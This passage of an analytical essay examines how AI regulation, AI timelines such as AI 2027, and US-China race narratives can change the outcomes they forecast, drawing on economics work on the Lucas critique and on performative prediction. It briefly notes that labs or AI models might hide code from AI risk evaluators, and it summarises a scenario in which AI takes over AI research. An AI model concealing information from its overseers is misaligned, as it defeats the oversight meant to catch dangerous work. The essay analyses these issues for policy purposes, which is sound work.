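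Governments also react. Officials who notice many training runs just under the threshold can lower it, and another country can invite companies to train there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving the newest AI chips only to companies that take part in the scheme, which would discourage them from leaving. It also predicts that the threshold will rise over time so that it covers only a few leading systems, and a higher threshold would be easier to avoid.

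A policy's effect on risk matters more than its effect on the number of models. If companies make their training runs safer to get a licence, reviewers may block fewer of them, but the risk could fall by more than you would guess from the number of models.

### Regulation triggered by a forecast

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so Jason Abaluck, one of Karger's co-authors, suggested regulating by forecast risk instead. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI forecasters called "evaluators" read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading lab, then estimate the chance of specified disasters if the lab continued its work. For example, they might forecast whether an AI-assisted biological incident would kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI released a future model without stronger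 safeguards. A high enough probability would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause that lasts until the forecast risk of resuming has stayed lower for a fixed period.

The five steps can be applied to this proposal. A government agency or its contractor would run the evaluators under rules set in advance, which by Lucas's standard should make reactions easier to predict. Abaluck thinks a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, but otherwise leaves the trigger level for later analysis. Until that level is set, nobody can say how many labs would be close enough to it to change their behaviour.

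The rule is meant to make labs take more care, for instance with AI that improves itself. Abaluck expects labs either to do this or to hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck would audit the records for completeness and punish wilful concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or deploy models, and criminal charges. AI models might also hide code from the evaluators, and Abaluck thinks this probably can't be prevented entirely.

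Concealment would undermine the forecasts that the rule depends on. Abaluck wants the evaluators to prove themselves against human forecasters before they go into use. But labs have little reason to hide anything in a trial without penalties, so the evaluators may become less accurate once penalties apply. The labs nearest the trigger would gain the most from concealment, and errors about those labs would do the most harm. Evaluators could allow for possible concealment, as Abaluck suggests, but an honest lab with similar records would then also look riskier. Surprise audits after the rule takes effect would be a better test than the trial.

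Scoring the evaluators is also hard, because they forecast what will happen if work continues, and a high forecast may cause a pause. Abaluck would test them on more frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark results of unreleased models. Accurate forecasts of these events would be encouraging but would not show how well the evaluators judge rare disasters. Abaluck also accepts that a regulator would learn more from forecasts of how each possible response would change the risk. The proposed forecasts can show that some action is needed, but not which action to take.

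### When reactions matter less

Some economists think the Lucas critique explains fewer forecast failures than is often assumed. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argued that economic forecasts fail mainly because of large, unexpected shifts in the average level of things such as growth, and much less because of changes in how people respond to policy. Hendry added that after such shifts, people may adopt simple forecasting rules, such as expecting the latest rate of growth to continue, and need not change those rules when policy changes.

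A simulation in the same paper weakens this reassurance. Halfway through 120 periods of artificial data, Hendry reversed three of the four numbers that linked two variables to their own past values. Standard tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time. Yet a model fitted to all the data sometimes got the direction of a response wrong, and Hendry concluded that policy advice based on it would be misleading.

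In the licensing example, suppose someone discovers a cheap training method that adds ten powerful models a year, all below the threshold, with or without a licence. Forecasts of 20 models without the licence and 17.5 with it would both be ten too low, but the difference of 2.5 would still be right. If companies redesign their training runs in response to the licence, however, the difference itself changes. Hendry's argument is therefore more reassuring for forecasting AI progress than for estimating a law's effect on it.

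In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) offered a way to tell when reactions are likely to be small. They call a policy change modest if it does not significantly alter people's beliefs about the kind of policy they live under. To test for this, they estimate the effect the change would have if beliefs stayed the same, then divide it by the standard deviation of such effects. If the result is near two, people may start to expect a different kind of policy and change their plans.

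Leeper and Zha found that a small but persistent policy change is more likely to make a model's estimates unreliable than a large but brief one. Suppose a central bank's monthly surprises typically have size 1 and their effects add up. Over a year, independent surprises partly cancel, so they typically total about √12, or 3.5. A single surprise of size 3 is about 0.9 times that usual total, while a surprise of size 1 in the same direction every month adds up to 12, or about 3.5 times the usual total. Using American data, they also found that many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, even though some have economically important effects.

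Few of the AI policies in this debate look modest in that sense. The test needs a record of similar policy changes, and a first pause or licence has none. A small adjustment to an existing reporting threshold might qualify as modest once companies have seen several such adjustments. A new licensing system might block few training runs, but it would affect companies' plans every year it lasted. A two-year pause would be both large and persistent. A treaty succeeds only if it changes what each country expects the others to do.

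A first emergency order, even one lasting only two weeks, could show companies a kind of policy they had never planned for, and they might react long after it ended. Leeper and Zha's model leaves out this possibility, because people in it already know which kinds of policy are possible and only have to work out which one is in force.

For a first licence, the forecaster has to estimate the reactions directly and show how much the estimated effect depends on them. In the version without early training, the forecaster would report that the licence could prevent between zero and five runs a year, and list the number of redesigned runs assumed for each figure.

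## Judging whether published timelines and race narratives change the outcome

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Millions of people may read one without changing anything they do. To show that a timeline changed the outcome, someone has to answer four questions:

1. Who read it?
2. What did those readers decide because of it?
3. Did their decisions change how fast AI advanced, or how safely?
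4. What would they have done anyway?

The fourth question is usually the hardest, because the same news affects both forecasts and decisions. When a new model performs surprisingly well, forecasters shorten their timelines, investors spend more and legislators worry more. The investors and legislators could react this way even if the forecasters had not published their timelines.

### Which way a short timeline pushes

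A short timeline can bring powerful AI closer or push it further away, depending on who believes it.

| Who believes it | Likely reaction | Effect on when powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Put more money into chips and data centres | Sooner |
| Rival companies and governments | Hurry, perhaps with less safety testing | Sooner |
| Legislators | Regulate AI or negotiate a slowdown | Later |
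| Researchers | Move from building AI to making it safe | Somewhat later, and with less risk |

Reactions to a forecast can partly cancel each other out. Suppose a widely read forecast attracts enough money to bring powerful AI forward by two months, but also makes a one-year slowdown ten percentage points more likely, which adds an average delay of 1.2 months. On these invented numbers, the forecast speeds AI up by 0.8 months. If it made the slowdown 20 points more likely instead, it would delay AI by 0.4 months. An analyst would need to estimate both reactions quite precisely to tell whether the forecast speeds AI up or delays it.

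### AI 2027 and its readers

The best-known recent timeline is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people, while the US and China cut corners on safety to keep up with each other.

The US vice president, JD Vance, read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look*. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Douthat's interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), appeared six days later. Vance did not reject the idea of pausing AI development, but wondered whether China would pause too.

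That answers the first question, but it is hard to find a decision that answers the second. That summer the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. It called for fewer regulatory barriers, roughly the opposite of a pause. Vance's concern about China also predates the scenario. ChinaTalk reported that, as a candidate for vice president, he already supported subsidies for American chip-making to "break our reliance on China". If *AI 2027* changed Vance's mind, the more likely sign is his willingness to discuss a pause at all.

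By September 2026 Vance sounded more uneasy about AI, but his concerns in Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) were about treating AI as a person and about certain uses of it, which is not what *AI 2027* warned of.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the scenario had a bad influence. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he called such material "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who think powerful AI is imminent will give these companies enormous sums. He also argued that many of the scenario's talking points had reached Washington.

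The charge is plausible, but investors had other reasons to spend. *AI 2027* noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted human-level AI within five years. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives as an example of hype turning into infrastructure, was announced more than two months before *AI 2027* was published. Later investors could also look at sales. Anthropic's coding tool was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo (2026). To support the charge, Marcus would need to identify an investor who invested more, or sooner, because of *AI 2027*.

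The evidence from Washington is mixed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent human-level AI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Marcus thinks Krishnan was annoyed because he had been misled, which would mean the White House once took the scenario seriously. But an adviser who rejects short timelines is unlikely to be basing policy on them. Marcus's own view that powerful AI was not coming this decade now looks wrong, but that doesn't affect the charge that the scenario works as marketing, since an accurate forecast can do that too.

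### What the authors wanted, and what they now forecast

*AI 2027* describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives its goal as predictive accuracy. It also aims to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future, and it includes a second, more hopeful ending in which development slows down. These aims partly answer the worry that the scenario could bring about the race it predicts, because it was meant to help readers see the race and avoid it. But readers can believe the prediction and ignore the warning, and the stated aims don't show which readers did.

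In July 2026 the AI Futures Project went further and proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. It wants the US and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and wants AI companies to be open about nearly everything except the models themselves. The group expected strong political resistance. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

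Four months later the group published a much shorter timeline. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post urges an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The forecast and the recommendation are consistent, but the headline forecast doesn't cover what would happen if the recommendation were followed.

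Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of such AI in 2027 is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown has a 20% chance. The overall chance is then

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%

If the post raised the chance of a slowdown to 40% by persuading enough people, the overall chance would fall to 46%. Both conditional forecasts would still be correct, but anyone who had quoted the 70% without its condition would be 24 percentage points too high.

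The condition also excludes the reaction that would delay AI but not those that would speed it up, such as extra investment and rivals moving faster. Publishing the forecast could therefore still help make it come true, while any delay it prompted would not count against it.

Comparing AI 2027 with events does not show how much the scenario influenced them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. If the scenario had not been published, the figure might have been 74% or 80%, and there is no way to check.

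The causes of a change in pace are more informative. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI's help with the work explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, forecasts are unlikely to have had a large direct effect, though they may have had an indirect one by encouraging the earlier investment that helped pay for that AI.

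### Did warnings about AI help create the leading labs?

Critics of AI warnings often cite the older example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

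The evidence on the first two questions is stronger for this case than for *AI 2027*. The readers are known, they made a large decision, and one of them named the warnings as a reason. But Altman's remark is only one founder's recollection, and he benefits if people see OpenAI's origins as a response to danger. Anthropic is a weaker example of a forecast influencing a decision, since its founders were reacting largely to progress they had seen firsthand.

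The last two questions are harder. Without the warnings, many of the same researchers would probably have built similar systems at Google or elsewhere, since the methods were already promising. But a new competitor can speed up the whole field, and it can also do safety research that others would have skipped. The warnings probably affected who leads AI development and when the competition began. It is much less clear whether they made AI more dangerous overall.

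### The race with China

The race narrative describes AI development as a contest that one company or country must win before its rivals. It includes a forecast that the rivals will race. If American officials believe this forecast and start racing, they give China a reason to race too. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of race talk from those of a real race, and raises concerns about careless safety work and a greater risk of conflict.

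In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", an essay arguing that the free world's survival was at stake and calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). This sequence is consistent with the essay having influenced the commission, but the commission exists to report to Congress on China, so it may have needed little persuading. A year or more later, the economists in the previous section's survey gave such a programme only a 15% chance of being adopted by the end of 2026.

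Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, data centres and energy. Transformer put the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion. Starting the fund was a real decision based on the essay's ideas, but the fund is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centres.

The best evidence of influence concerns American limits on chip exports, where we can identify the readers, the decision and a path between them. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned about China's progress in AI and called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022. Transformer, citing reporting by *WIRED*, traces the work to a few officials from the same small circle of policy groups, including Jason Matheny, who had worked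 at Schmidt's commission. The controls probably slowed China down, so in this case the race narrative did not simply speed everyone up.

The Trump administration then used the same narrative to defend different policies. It repealed Biden's executive order on AI, and its AI adviser David Sacks argued that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, including American chips in China. Governments can use the narrative to justify either restricting chip sales or allowing them, so it can't by itself explain which policy they choose. It probably makes some policies harder to propose, though. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has led Congress to give up domestic regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

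Powerful people sometimes hear the race narrative and aren't persuaded. Transformer repeats a report that in 2017 Altman sought billions of dollars in public funding for OpenAI by warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official decided it was only a sales pitch.

### Is the narrative simply true?

Some evidence suggests that China is racing anyway, in which case the race narrative only describes an existing rivalry, and officials would be foolish to ignore it. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, want to build artificial general intelligence, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl worried that if China dominated AI worldwide, its models would spread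 the Communist Party's values to other countries. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy.

Competing to lead in AI is different from racing to be first to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper on race rhetoric, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, called the narrative of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". The paper argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, while the strong version of this narrative comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who profit from it. It also argued that the companies racing to artificial general intelligence are mostly American and are racing each other. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan concentrates on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, and that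 the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. The Transformer article draws on joint research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent. Rendall and colleagues conclude more cautiously that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the US should avoid provoking it.

For the narrative to be self-fulfilling, China would have to change course because of it. The narrative has clearly helped to shape American policy, but there is little evidence that it has changed what China does. The AI Action Plan came out while the policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a believable account of how the harm would happen, but it is only one remark.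 By May 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, so the narrative had not ruled out cooperation.

### Forecasting each choice separately

If publishing a forecast changes the outcome, one remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each decision people might make in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when this works.

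Their example is an epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. As in the earlier example of a government that steps in above 0.5, no single forecast can be correct. But a forecaster can publish two forecasts, one that predicts many cases without distancing and one that predicts few cases with it. Officials read them and impose distancing, and both forecasts remain true. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution.

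The remedy works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and no confounder influences both the decision and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues proved that these requirements can't be relaxed if a forecaster knows only what influences what, and not how strongly. Without them, a correct forecast may not exist for every choice.

AI timelines fail the first requirement. Even in the branch with no slowdown, where governments do nothing, a short timeline can attract investors, help companies hire, and convince rivals that they must hurry. The publisher therefore still has to find a fixed point for that branch, which requires knowing how strongly readers will react.

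A publisher could make its forecast conditional on how others react to it. With two possible levels each of government action, investment, hiring and rivals' beliefs, this would require 16 forecasts. Nobody could tell afterwards which one to check, because rivals don't publish their beliefs.

Timelines can fail the second requirement too. In the earlier invented model of a pause, the chance of disaster given a pause was 61%, because most pauses followed a shock. Suppose an alarming forecast makes governments more willing to pause in calm times, raising the chance of a pause without a shock from 0.3% to 3%. Out of 100,000 worlds, 2,940 now have a pause without a shock, and 147 of those have a disaster. Another 1,200 have a pause after a shock, and 900 of those have a disaster. The total is 1,047 disasters in 4,140 worlds with a pause, or 25%. The forecast has cut the "if yes" figure by more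 than half, even though a pause works as well as before.

### Why accuracy scores can still reward a wrong forecast

Even when both requirements hold, a forecaster can score better by lying under ordinary scoring. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker wants an event to happen and picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast. The true chance is 50% under option A and 25% under option B. The penalty is the squared difference between forecast and result. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker picks A and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks B, the worse option. The forecast for B is correct, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19 because B's result is easier to predict. Nobody checks the false forecast for A because A was not chosen.

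AI timelines offer a similar opportunity to exaggerate. If a frightening forecast of what happens without a slowdown helps bring about a slowdown, that forecast is never scored. Nor is a forecast of disaster under a regulation that legislators then reject. This does not mean that anyone is exaggerating on purpose. The AI Futures Project explains the changes to its timelines in some detail and promised to revise them in both directions.

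Boeken and colleagues offer two ways to fix the scoring. The first scores the forecaster mainly on how well the chosen option turns out, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse option worth recommending. This requires everyone to agree on what counts as a good result and to know roughly how much better one option is than another. The second estimates how far the forecasts are from the true rates by observing many similar cases, with at least two for every option tried. It could work for repeated decisions, but not for the first international slowdown of AI.

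### What a publisher can do

Anyone who publishes a timeline can at least make its assumptions visible. A forecast of AI that can replace the best human researchers might come with a summary like this, again with invented numbers:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy assumed | No law or agreement delays leading AI companies' work by six months or more before 2028 |
| Forecast if that holds | 60% by the end of 2027 |
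| Forecast if it does not | 15% by the end of 2027 |
| Chance of such a delay | 20% |
| Likeliest reason for a delay | A serious AI accident |
| Reactions included | Investors and rival companies respond to this forecast as they did to earlier ones |
| Reactions left out | A new government programme to beat China |

Readers can then calculate the overall chance, 51%, or use their own estimate of how likely a delay is. The 45-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a slowdown alone, because the most likely reason for a delay is an accident, which would itself change how companies behave. The last two rows show which reactions readers still have to add and which the forecast already includes, so that they don't count those twice.

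The headline should also match the forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, explained at the time that the scenario was closer to the fast end of what the team expected. Many readers missed this, and in November 2025 the authors added a clarification to the scenario itself. A later year or a range in the title would have been duller but misled fewer people.

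Publishers could also collect evidence that most arguments about influence lack. Before releasing a forecast, they could ask some officials, investors and lab employees about their plans for the next year, then ask a few months later what changed and why. People don't always know or admit what influenced them, but their earlier plans would give some idea of what they would have done without the forecast.
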